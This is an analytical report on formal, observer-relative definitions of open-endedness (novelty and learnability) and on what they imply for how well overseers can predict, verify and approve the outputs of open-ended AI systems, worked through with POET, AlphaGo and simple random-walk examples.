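# Observer-relative definitions of open-endedness and the oversight of open-ended AI systems

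## What open-ended systems are and what overseers do

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing new things without settling on a final answer. The usual example is biological evolution, which has run for billions of years and produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain. Human science and technology are also open-ended. Most computer programs are not. A conventional learning algorithm, for example, stops once it has solved the problem it was given or failed to. Since the early 1990s, a small group of researchers has tried to write programs that keep producing new things, and language models that can both propose and judge ideas have made this work much more central to AI research.

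People run open-ended systems to get outputs, or artifacts, that nobody had thought of. These may be proofs, programs, designs or trained controllers. The overseer, meaning the person or body who must approve, check or stop the system, would normally like to know what it will produce. That is difficult when the artifacts are meant to be new, and more so under recent formal definitions, which define open-endedness by what an observer fails to predict.

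### Two examples

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation, together with the agents that cross them. Each agent is a hull on two legs, with a small neural network controlling its hips and knees. A few numbers describe the terrain: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained agent.

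From there POET repeats three operations. It randomly alters existing courses to make new ones, trains each walker on its own course, and periodically tests the walkers on each other's courses, replacing a course's walker if another does better. POET makes new courses from an existing one only once its walker scores 200 points, roughly enough to reach the far end. To exclude courses that are too easy or too hard, it adds a new course to the population only if the walker that course inherits scores between 50 and 300 on it. It favours the more novel candidates and removes the oldest courses when the population is full.

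One swap replaced a walker that had learned to shuffle forward on flat ground without standing up. At iteration 400, POET generated a course with small stumps from the flat one and copied the shuffling walker to it, where the copy kept stumbling. After several hundred more iterations, the copy had learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it displaced the shuffler and eventually scored 349. The shuffling gait reached 309 with the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues also trained the shuffler only on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, and its gait hardly changed.

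Training directly on the hard courses did not work. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and ran the same training method from scratch five times on each. The best scores on three of them were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where success means 230. The walkers had learned to freeze in front of an obstacle, because a fall loses 100 points. The comparison slightly favours POET, which had already solved the test courses. But a gradual curriculum leading directly to the target, with as much computation as POET had used, also fell short on the harder courses, and POET itself solved none of the hardest class when the experimenters switched the swaps off. The detours did help, and Wang and colleagues hold that nobody can predict where or when useful ones will appear.

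The Google DeepMind position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) classifies POET as open-ended for a human observer, but predicts that it will plateau once its agents can solve every terrain the encoding allows.

Language models have since replaced random alteration. In FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, a language model writes variants of existing programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the model uses the high-scoring programs to write the next round. Hughes and colleagues describe the results as programs that represent new mathematical knowledge. FunSearch is narrower than POET in one way, because the programs keep changing while the mathematical problem stays fixed, but its artifacts matter much more to people outside the laboratory. By 2026 the range of applications was much wider. In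 *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, and they list applications in program synthesis, scientific discovery, robotics and generated game worlds. They add that fully open-ended AI systems are not yet in wide use.

### How the observer entered the definition

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. Its researchers built small digital worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, filled them with self-copying programs or simulated creatures, and hoped that complexity would start to grow rapidly. To measure whether it did, Mark Bedau proposed a set of "activity statistics" in 1992, meant to capture the degree of open-endedness in such a world. Geb later passed the test's highest bar, but Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017)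 recall in *Open-endedness* that this satisfied hardly anyone. People watching these worlds saw creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else. That complaint already depends on an observer, because it compares what a person finds impressive with what the statistics measure.

Researchers define open-endedness in several ways. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several definitions, including Bedau's from 1998 (the continuing creation of significantly new adaptive responses) and one from 2008 that requires only the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts with a rough definition, the ability to keep producing "novelty and/or complexity", which leaves unsettled a real disagreement about whether novelty, complexity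 or both are required. *Open-Endedness* (Stepney and Beslon, 2016) describes an attempt to be more rigorous by sorting novelty into variation, innovation and emergence. *Open Ended Evolution Perspectives from the OEE Workshop in York* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) concluded that there is more than one interesting kind of open-ended evolution.

In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) drew up a simpler list of kinds of open-endedness. They put first the ongoing generation of "interesting" new entities and interactions, but conceded that "interesting" made the category vague and subjective. They could not simply drop the word, as a very simple system that Arend Hintze presented in the same journal issue suggests. It keeps generating new entities, but they are all statistically much alike. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*,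 Taylor (2020) discusses the accompanying claim that this system meets every requirement anyone had proposed for open-ended evolution. If it does, the requirements were missing something that looks a lot like a judgement of what is worth noticing.

In a 2016 workshop talk about the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness, Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued that interestingness is subjective. Their 2017 article with Joel Lehman illustrates this with bicycle gears, which look like a real innovation only if the world contains hills and somebody wants to climb them. Without hills, the same mechanism would not seem impressive. Stanley and colleagues still thought researchers could formalise subjective notions such as impressiveness, while giving up some of their hopes for a foolproof objective measure.

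Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raised a different doubt in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*. Hughes and colleagues cite them as opponents of quantification, but *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder summary. On that account, Stepney and Hickinbotham studied an arms race with parasites in an artificial chemistry, began with generic measures, and then needed measures made specially for the innovations that had appeared. They argued that any analysis of open-endedness will have to do the same. On this view, open-endedness can be measured, but not with a complete set of measures fixed beforehand. Packard and colleagues similarly note that statistics cover only the kinds of entity that somebody specified in advance.

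*OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, points out that an agent rewarded for a fixed measure of novelty can accumulate trivial solutions that differ only superficially. To address this, it uses a language model to stand in for human judgements of what is interesting. There is still no agreed standard measure of open-endedness, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes the definition itself as under debate.

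The alternative was to accept the observer and make it part of the definition. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any moment, the process will later generate something new from that observer's perspective. The observer can be a person with inscrutable tastes or an algorithm with an explicit novelty score. The definition is clear, but it admits almost anything. For example, a machine that sets itself the goal of counting to ever larger numbers is open-ended for a naive observer who finds each number new. Sigaud and colleagues recognize this and suggest that demanding observers could insist on "interestingly new" items, which brings back the word "interesting" but leaves the observer to decide what counts.

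Hughes and colleagues tried to define what it means for something to be new to an observer. Their observer predicts future artifacts from past ones, and a system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Artifacts are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, still less predictable ones always come later. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict. Random noise is not open-ended, because an observer soon learns all there is to learn about it. POET is open-ended, at least for a while, because its random alterations keep producing unexpected courses, but each alteration is small enough that a course's ancestry is a good predictor of its features. A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. In the paper's example, a stream of aircraft designs is open-ended for a human student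 of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't make sense of the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds none of them surprising.

This also lets Hughes and colleagues answer the worry about subjectivity. Once someone fixes the observer, experiments can test whether a given system is open-ended. They call the choice of observer a free parameter of great importance.

### Prediction, verification and approval

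The observer in this definition only watches and predicts. Hughes and colleagues require that it not intervene on the system, whereas an overseer is there to intervene. The word "oversight" covers several different things an overseer might do.

The editor of a mathematics journal does not know what will arrive tomorrow. She may guess that somebody will soon extend last year's big theorem, but she could not write out the proof. She is bad at prediction, which means saying beforehand what will arrive. When a manuscript does arrive, she sends it to a referee, who works through the argument and reports whether it holds. This is verification, which means establishing that an artifact has a stated property once it exists. She then decides whether to print the manuscript, which is approval.

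The three acts are easy to separate. An editor can reject a proof as dull even after a referee finds it correct. Medical journal editors regularly publish trials that no referee has rerun, so approval can rest on partial verification. An editor who correctly predicts that a correspondent will soon send another false proof that the circle can be squared has no reason to publish it.

POET shows the same split between predicting a result and checking it. At iteration 400, nobody could have predicted that a course with stumps would eventually fix the walker's gait on flat ground, but anybody could check the result afterwards by running the walker and reading its score. Overseers have little need to approve anything here, since a bad walker in a simulation hurts no one.

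That last point limits the comparison with journals. A manuscript does nothing while it sits on the editor's desk, so its contents can surprise her without causing harm. An AI agent with access to a mailbox or a laboratory may have acted before any referee sees what it produced, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the danger grows when open-ended systems take immediate action in their environment. The overseer then has to approve the system before its artifacts exist, so prediction matters again. Even at a journal, verification fails if submissions become too difficult for any available referee to follow, however long the review can take.

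### The question

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues almost unchanged and conclude that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". They argue that novelty guarantees later artifacts that are harder to foresee, which limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. They imagine a system that produces scientific discoveries, some benign and others enabling dangerous biological agents, where no one can tell at the outset which it will produce. If they are right, at least part of the problem comes from the concept of open-endedness, and a better-organised overseer would still face it.

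Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as increasingly unpredictable by design, but they also stress learnability. People who guide such a system need to understand its artifacts at least in part, and this gets harder as the artifacts grow more complex. If people can no longer understand the artifacts, the system may become unsafe. It also stops being learnable for those people, so by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them. A system therefore stays open-ended for its overseers only while they can keep learning from it.

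So one definition supports both a warning that overseers cannot predict what an open-ended system will produce and some hope that they can keep up with it. Whether the two are compatible depends on who the observer is, whether that observer keeps learning, and how much of the overseer's work requires prediction.

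## Stating the definition for a particular system and observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness with two inequalities about an observer's prediction error. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered by time. An observer who has seen only the first t artifacts has a statistical model that can predict the artifact at any later time T. The loss, ℓ(t,T), measures how bad that prediction is.

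### Novelty and learnability

A system is novel for the observer if:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". E is the expected value, an average over any randomness in the artifacts. An observer could approximate it by watching many identical copies of the system and averaging the losses.

"For every t" means that the condition must hold whenever the observer stops learning, whether after ten artifacts or ten million. "For every T" means that any later artifact can be the standard of comparison, and "there is at least one T′" means that the frozen model predicts some artifact after T worse than it predicts T. The artifacts between T and T′ may be easy to predict, and the formula doesn't specify how far apart T and T′ are or how much worse the prediction gets. But T′ can serve as the next T, so the frozen model's expected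 loss keeps reaching new highs forever.

A system is learnable if:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Here the target stays the same while the observer's knowledge changes. For any artifact and any two moments before it, the observer must expect to predict the artifact better from the later moment. This condition is strict because all three quantifiers are "for every". The system would fail if seeing one extra artifact didn't help the observer predict some artifact a thousand steps away.

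The losses ℓ(t,T) can be arranged in a table with a row for each t and a column for each T. Novelty requires that higher losses keep appearing as one reads right along each row, and learnability requires that losses fall at every step down each column. Sheth and colleagues use a separate symbol for the observer's state of knowledge and also average over any randomness in the observer, but their inequalities are the same. Neither inequality restricts ℓ(t,t+1), the loss of an observer who has kept up and is predicting the next artifact, which matters a good deal when the observer is also an overseer.

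### Two televisions

The noisy television example comes from research on artificial curiosity. Programmers who want an agent to explore can reward it for encountering things it predicts badly. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains that such an agent may settle in front of a screen of static, because static never becomes predictable. Under a definition of open-endedness based on surprise, static could wrongly count as open-ended for the same reason.

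Hughes and colleagues argue that theirs does not, because static stops being novel once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed.

The formula excludes static even earlier than that. Suppose the observer predicts the brightness of one pixel, which varies at random with a variance of 1, by averaging its brightness over the t frames seen so far. The expected squared error is 1 + 1/t, which is 2 after one frame, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. The error falls with every frame, so learnability holds. But it does not depend on T, so an observer who stops after ten frames will find frame 1,000 exactly as hard to predict as frame 11. Static therefore fails the novelty condition from the start, while the observer is still learning.

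If someone periodically switches the television to another random distribution, chosen arbitrarily, each switch can surprise the viewer. But the switched television is not learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one. If T is just after a switch and the two earlier moments are just before it, watching more of the current channel doesn't help the viewer predict the next one, so the loss stays flat, whereas learnability requires it to fall.

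This verdict depends on the regular timing, which Hughes and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the channel has the same small chance of changing at every frame, and each new channel is drawn independently from the same distribution. Then one more frame of history always makes prediction slightly easier, because the last channel the viewer saw is more likely to still be on. A more distant frame is always slightly harder to predict, because the channel is more likely to have changed by then. With squared error as the loss, both conditions hold, although the channels are as arbitrary as before.

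### Artifact, observer, loss and horizon

Applying the formulas to a real system requires four choices, and the first is what to count as an artifact. For POET, Hughes and colleagues count each pair of obstacle course and walker. For AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, they count the successive policies that training produces, not the games or the moves. This choice can determine whether a system counts as open-ended. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is much like the static, and they classify it as not open-ended for any observer who can model its training data. They concede that a series of models, each retrained on new data, could arguably be open-ended.

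As with the statistics that Packard and colleagues discuss, anything not named in advance goes unmeasured. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, adds that open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. An observer who counts only finished policies could miss a striking change in how the system trains them.

The second choice is the observer. Hughes and colleagues show why this choice matters with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against themselves. An expert finds the policies novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play. The expert can also win more often by studying them, yet training keeps producing policies that beat even a human who has studied the earlier ones. So the system is open-ended for the expert. An average player is surprised sooner, but the play eventually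 becomes so unusual that this player can't work out how to improve by studying it, and learnability fails. An oracle who knows the perfect strategy, and predicts only how often each policy will win against it, never finds any policy novel.

The oracle's verdict also depends on what it is predicting. An oracle that knows perfect play could still mispredict an imperfect program's individual moves, because knowing the best moves is not enough to predict the program's mistakes. Part of the disagreement between the oracle and the expert may therefore come from differences in the loss rather than in their knowledge of Go.

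A system can be open-ended for an expert without having explored everything. Other researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage.

The third choice is the loss, which represents "interestingness" in the definition. A student who follows another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and attend closely to a new method that gets better results. The student's loss therefore counts errors about the method but not the font. Two observers with the same knowledge can disagree about a system because they care about different features of it.

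The last part to specify is the horizon, the length of time over which the observer watches. A system is infinitely open-ended if it stays open-ended however long the horizon is, and finitely open-ended if it stays so only up to some time τ. Hughes and colleagues classify AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, as finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month. Its novelty begins to level off after that, because of limits on the tasks and on the size of the agent's network.

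A horizon can also end because of the observer. Someone reading a well-ordered series of Wikipedia articles keeps being surprised, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader's memory fills up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so a longer history stops helping and learnability fails. On a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty would fail first, once the reader had understood every article.

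The finite version restricts t and T to times before τ but does not specify where T′ may fall. If T′ must also come before τ, no system can satisfy the condition, because some artifact in any finite run has the highest expected loss and no later artifact exceeds it. If T′ may come later, the condition depends on artifacts that the observer will never see. Hughes and colleagues presumably mean something looser, such as that expected loss keeps reaching new highs until close to τ.

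### Two rules for the observer

Whoever sets the loss must do so in advance, without any knowledge of the system, and the loss must treat predictions and artifacts equally. Without these rules, an observer could ignore the system's output, make up a private sequence that was novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student who judges a stack of papers by inventing a separate line of research instead of reading them.

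The rule closes that loophole, but it is hard to reconcile with Stepney and Hickinbotham's view that measures must fit the innovations that appear. An observer who isn't allowed to look at the system first can't tailor the loss to it. The observer could use a very broad loss that counts every feature of an artifact, but such a loss will also count a lot of noise.

The observer must also not intervene on the system. Hughes and colleagues liken this to the condition, from earlier work on artificial evolution, that evolving individuals should decide for themselves how to interact with their world. They allow a system to observe itself, as AlphaGo does when it trains against its own policy. Once feedback from this observation is used to improve the system, they call the observer a proxy observer, because it is no longer external to the system.

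The training method ROTATE shows how easily these roles get mixed up in practice. It trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, for example in the cooking game Overcooked, by repeatedly generating new partners for it. To show that the method is open-ended, *ROTATE* (2025) takes the generated partners as the artifacts and the learning agent as the observer. The loss is the agent's regret, or how much better the partner's ideal teammate would have scored than the agent did. The observer is part of the system, because its weaknesses determine which partner comes next.

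*ROTATE* states that novelty holds "by construction" because each new partner is trained to maximise the current agent's regret. This doesn't guarantee novelty, which requires later partners to be harder for a fixed earlier agent, whereas the method trains each new partner against the newest agent. If the search found the partner with the highest regret for the agent at time t, no later partner could be harder for that agent, and novelty would fail. This failure isn't certain, because the actual objective also rewards partners for being competent. In most of the tasks, the highest regret in each round falls as training goes on, but this doesn't show whether novelty holds, because it compares each agent only with the partner made for it. A proper test would keep the old agents and pair them with later partners.

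### Two dull processes that qualify

A careful observer who follows both rules can still judge a very boring system to be open-ended. The two examples below are this report's own and do not come from Hughes and colleagues.

In the first example, the system is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The artifact is the number's current value. The observer knows how the process works and predicts that every future value will equal the last one seen, which is the best available guess. The loss is the squared error.

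Between t and T the number takes T − t steps. Each step contributes 1 to the expected squared error, and the products of different steps average to zero because the tosses are independent. So the expected loss is ℓ(t,T) = T − t.

| Last value seen | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t = 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| t = 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

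The coin-flip walk satisfies the novelty condition because, for any t and T, choosing T′ = T + 1 raises the loss from T − t to T + 1 − t. It satisfies the learnability condition because moving from t to any later t′ lowers the loss from T − t to T − t′. Both conditions hold forever, so the walk is infinitely open-ended for this observer.

Yet the observer learns nothing about how the walk works, because it knew the rule at the start. It learns only the number's current value. The loss one step ahead is 1 at the start and is still 1 after a million steps.

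The second process has an average of zero and tends to drift back towards it. Each value is 1/√2 (about 0.707) times the previous one, plus fresh random noise with a variance of 0.5. An observer who knows this predicts future values by multiplying the last observed value by 1/√2 for every step ahead.

One step ahead, the expected squared error is the variance of the new noise, 0.5. Two steps ahead, half of that error remains, because 0.707 squared is 0.5, and new noise adds another 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Continuing this way gives ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t).

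| Last value seen | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| t = 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| t = 3 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| t = 4 | – | – | – | 0.5 |

Every row still rises and every column still falls, so the hovering process is also open-ended. But its loss never goes above 1, the loss an observer would get by guessing zero every time. The novelty condition requires only that losses keep increasing, and they can do so by ever smaller amounts without passing a fixed ceiling.

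The television with randomly timed switches can behave in the same way. Its losses are those in the second table if each channel shows one constant brightness, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and the channel has a 70.7 per cent chance of staying the same at each frame.

Sigaud and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their earlier definition, which admits the machine that counts to ever larger numbers. For a naive observer, it also admits an agent that sets itself ever higher target speeds that approach but never reach its top speed. The newer definition excludes the counting machine for an observer who has worked out the rule, because they predict every number perfectly. An observer who always predicts that the last number they saw will repeat would have a loss of (T − t)², and for them the machine would meet both conditions.

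An observer may care about the position of a coin-flip walk, as a trader may care a great deal about a price that moves in roughly this way. The loss also has to be fixed before anyone knows what the system is, so it can't be chosen to ignore the walk. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, also find novelty and learnability insufficient, though their reason is that an agent can satisfy both without getting better at anything.

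### Repairs and variants

Because an observer can only estimate an expected loss, Hughes and colleagues suggest that it may help to subtract an estimate of the irreducible noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this for curious agents that predict both the next observation and the variance around it. Their reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. In one test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A standard network's errors stayed large on the random pairs. The modified network learned to predict a high variance for those pairs, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair became similar.

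The repair can mean two things for the coin-flip walk. One is to subtract the variance of the noise in a single step, which is 1, from every entry, so that the first row of the table becomes 0, 1, 2, 3. Both conditions still hold, because subtracting the same constant from both sides of an inequality doesn't affect whether it is true. Subtracting 0.5 from the hovering process doesn't help either, for the same reason.

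The other possibility is to subtract all the noise that arrives between t and T. Every entry in both tables then becomes zero, so both conditions fail and the definition excludes the dull processes. But this may remove too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's novelty to its random alterations. An observer who knew POET's code and had enough computing power to work out the odds of every outcome would be in the same position as the observer of the walk. For that observer, the subtraction would leave POET with no novelty either.

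The subtraction is also hard to do. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty as extremely challenging, since most methods need strong assumptions or huge amounts of data. They reward an agent for how much its predictive model has improved since the last update. By that standard, the walk and the hovering process would both score zero for an observer who already knows their rules. The standard seems closer to what most people mean by learning, but it differs from learnability because a system can be learnable while the observer's model of it stays the same.

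Hughes and colleagues also sketch a version of learnability that uses probabilities:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ

This compares the losses in a single run and requires only that the later prediction is unlikely to do as badly as the earlier one, or worse. It is stronger for the two dull processes unless δ is large, although they call it weaker and more practical. One step before the target, the prediction for the coin-flip walk is always wrong by exactly 1. Two steps before, it is wrong by 0 or 2 with equal chances, so half the time the observer would have done better without the latest value. Three steps before, it is wrong by 1 in three cases out of four. These cases tie with the one-step prediction, and ties count against learnability, so the walk fails for any δ up to 0.75.

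For the hovering process with bell-shaped noise, the one-step prediction is worse than the two-step prediction about 39 per cent of the time. With a distant target and two neighbouring starting points, the figure approaches 50 per cent, so the process fails for any δ below one half. The same would happen in almost any system with a lot of chance in it, because one more artifact rarely helps much in predicting a distant target, and which of two similar predictions lands closer is a matter of luck. Hughes and colleagues suggest that δ could depend on the times involved, and it would probably have to. They suggest loosening novelty in a similar way, by requiring that the loss is unlikely to fall as T increases. The walk does not easily meet that condition either, since its distance from the last value seen often shrinks at the next step.

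Their last variant replaces the loss with the number of bits the observer needs to write down an artifact, given the history so far. A system is novel if later artifacts keep needing more bits, and learnable if a longer history reduces the number. They conjecture that this is equivalent to the main definition under suitable conditions. In the coin-flip walk, an artifact one step ahead needs 1 bit on average, two steps ahead 1.5, three steps about 1.81 and four steps 2.03. The walk still passes on average, but the number of bits grows by roughly half a bit for each doubling of the distance, much more slowly than T − t.

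The compression formulas do not contain an average, though, and a single run can violate them. If the walk goes up and then down, it ends where it started. Recording that outcome takes 1 bit from two steps before and 1 bit from one step before, so the extra history does not shorten the record.

Recording the hovering process exactly would take infinitely many bits, since its values can be any real number, so the compression version allows approximate records. With bell-shaped noise and a permitted average squared error of 0.25, the observer needs 0.5 bits for one step ahead, 0.79 for two and 0.90 for three. The process passes again, even though the number of bits approaches a limit of 1. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing the whole curve of bits against error, so that the result doesn't depend on one permitted error. In one strict form of this comparison, the error left over must rise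 along the rows and fall down the columns for every number of bits. The hovering process meets even this condition, although the error left over never exceeds 1.

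## Working out what the overseer cannot predict

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument that overseers cannot foresee harm, in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their 2026 position paper. They start from the novelty condition, which guarantees that an observer who stops learning will keep meeting less predictable artifacts. They assume that a higher loss on an artifact means the observer gave it a lower probability, so the system will always go on to produce something the observer thought less likely. They argue that if people can't tell which artifacts are coming, they can't tell whether those artifacts will be safe, and so can't properly assess the risk of letting the system run. The argument applies to every open-ended system, because novelty is part of the definition.

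Sheth and colleagues also argue, more informally, that open-ended systems are unpredictable because they lack a stated objective. Programmers train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent to score highly on a stated reward, so anyone who knows the reward can expect high-scoring behaviour. Many open-ended systems do lack such an objective, but the definition doesn't require this. AlphaGo trained to win at Go, a clear objective, and Hughes and colleagues still count it as open-ended for an expert. The claim that all open-ended systems are unpredictable therefore has to rest on novelty.

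### From loss to probability

A higher loss implies a lower probability for a single artifact in one run, but not necessarily for averages. Sheth and colleagues have in mind cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability the observer gave to whatever appeared. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.25 gives 2 bits, and 0.001 gives about 10 bits. But novelty compares expected losses, and an average loss can rise while the average probability rises too.

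Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 1 bit. For a later artifact, the observer gives what appears a probability of 0.9 in four runs out of five and 0.001 in the remaining run. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 9.97, or about 2.1 bits, so by the definition the later artifact is less predictable. But the average probability the observer gives to what appears is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.72, which is well above the 0.5 for the earlier artifact.

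This observer is a little overconfident, but an observer whose probabilities are exactly right can have the same problem. Suppose one outcome has an 80 per cent chance and 200 others have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The expected loss is about 2.25 bits and the average probability is 0.64. Both are lower for a fair coin, at 1 bit and 0.5. Waiting for an even later artifact would not help either. Expected loss and average probability can both keep rising forever if each new artifact has a slightly more probable top outcome than the last and a vastly larger number of unlikely outcomes.

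The easiest repair is to state the conclusion in terms of expected loss instead of probabilities. Novelty guarantees, by definition, that some later artifact will have a higher expected loss for a frozen observer. With cross-entropy, it also guarantees a lower geometric mean of the probabilities, an average that multiplies them instead of adding them. In the first example, the geometric mean falls from 0.5 to about 0.23.

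The repaired version is arguably more worrying for an overseer than the original. An observer who is usually right but occasionally astonished can have a high average probability, even though the artifacts that astonish the observer may be the ones that do the damage. Expected loss gives those cases a lot of weight.

But a system that becomes less predictable over time can still be quite predictable. In the hovering process, which keeps drifting back towards zero, a frozen observer's expected squared error rises forever but never passes 1. If an error of that size is harmless, the overseer can tolerate it however long the system runs. Novelty implies that a frozen observer's forecasts get worse, but not that they ever become useless.

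### Fixed and updating overseers

An overseer who judges a system only once is a fixed overseer, like the frozen observer in the novelty condition. An updating overseer studies each artifact before judging the next.

The coin-flip walk shows how much the two can differ. An overseer who sees only the starting position, zero, predicts the position at step 100 with an expected squared error of 100, compared with 1 for an overseer who has seen every step up to the 99th.

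Learnability guarantees an updating overseer some advantage of this kind, but the definition doesn't specify how large it is or limit how surprising the next artifact can be to someone who has seen all the earlier ones.

To see this, suppose the steps vary in length and the overseer knows each length in advance, so the coin decides only the direction. The expected squared error is then the sum of the squared lengths of the remaining steps up to the target. That sum grows as the target moves further away and shrinks as the overseer observes more steps, so the walk is novel and learnable whatever the lengths are, as long as none is zero. The table gives the expected squared error at step 100 for three versions of the walk.

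| Length of step k | Fixed overseer, judging at step 0 | Updating overseer, judging at step 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| √k | 5,050 | 100 |
| 1/√k | about 5.2 | 0.01 |

All three walks are open-ended, but the overseer's error differs between them. When the steps grow, an overseer who has watched everything has as large an error at step 100 as someone who never looked at the original walk, and the error keeps growing. When the steps shrink, the updating overseer's error falls towards zero, while the fixed overseer's error still grows without limit, though very slowly.

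An overseer may even be able to predict the next artifact with zero loss. Suppose each artifact consists of the walk's current position and an announcement of its next move, and the loss counts only errors about the position. An overseer who reads every announcement is never wrong about the next position. The overseer's errors about positions two or more steps ahead still grow with distance, and the system still meets both conditions. A laboratory that publishes the plan of each experiment before running it is somewhat similar.

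So we cannot infer from whether a system is open-ended how surprised an attentive overseer will be. Other definitions do set a rate, but not for the overseer's surprise. Zhu and Van Roy measure the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given average reward. They call the environment open-ended only if some agent can make that quantity grow at least in proportion to time. A row of slot machines is not open-ended by this definition, because naming the best machine takes only a fixed number of bits, however long the agent plays. This rate measures what the agent has to learn about its environment, and an overseer's surprise at what the agent then does could be larger or smaller.

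Surprise can grow simply because overseers look less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must process intermediate actions and outputs that AI agents generate faster than anyone can meaningfully review. If an overseer has time to read only one position in fifty of the original coin-flip walk, the expected squared error on each position read is 50 instead of 1, even though the walk itself hasn't changed. If a system speeds up and its reviewers don't, they gradually change from updating overseers into something close to fixed ones.

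Sheth and colleagues mostly have a fixed overseer in mind. They ask what anyone can foresee "when starting to run this system", and they describe the observer in the novelty condition as static. The repaired form of their argument holds for somebody who has to approve a system once, before an indefinitely long run, because the system will always go on to produce artifacts that this person would predict less accurately than any seen so far. Yet they also define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks even when the artifacts are novel, and they recommend oversight that adapts along with the system. An overseer who continues to observe the system can do both, but has to keep making new forecasts because novelty makes each one less accurate over time.

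### Artifacts and their properties

Sheth and colleagues also infer that an overseer who doesn't know which artifacts will come can't know whether they will be safe. That doesn't follow, because an unpredictable artifact can have a predictable property. Each toss moves the coin-flip walk by 1, so its position is even after an even number of steps. An observer at step 0 can predict the position after a million steps only to within a thousand or so either way, but can be certain that it will be even.

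Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, accept that the products of an open-ended search may look impossible to predict from its starting conditions, but suggest that "higher-level regularities" may be predictable. They propose running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. A thousand copies of the coin-flip walk would end up in many different places, but at each step their positions would be all even or all odd. They also propose a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. These are suggestions for research, and the paper's biological examples include both a success and a failure. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological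 damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

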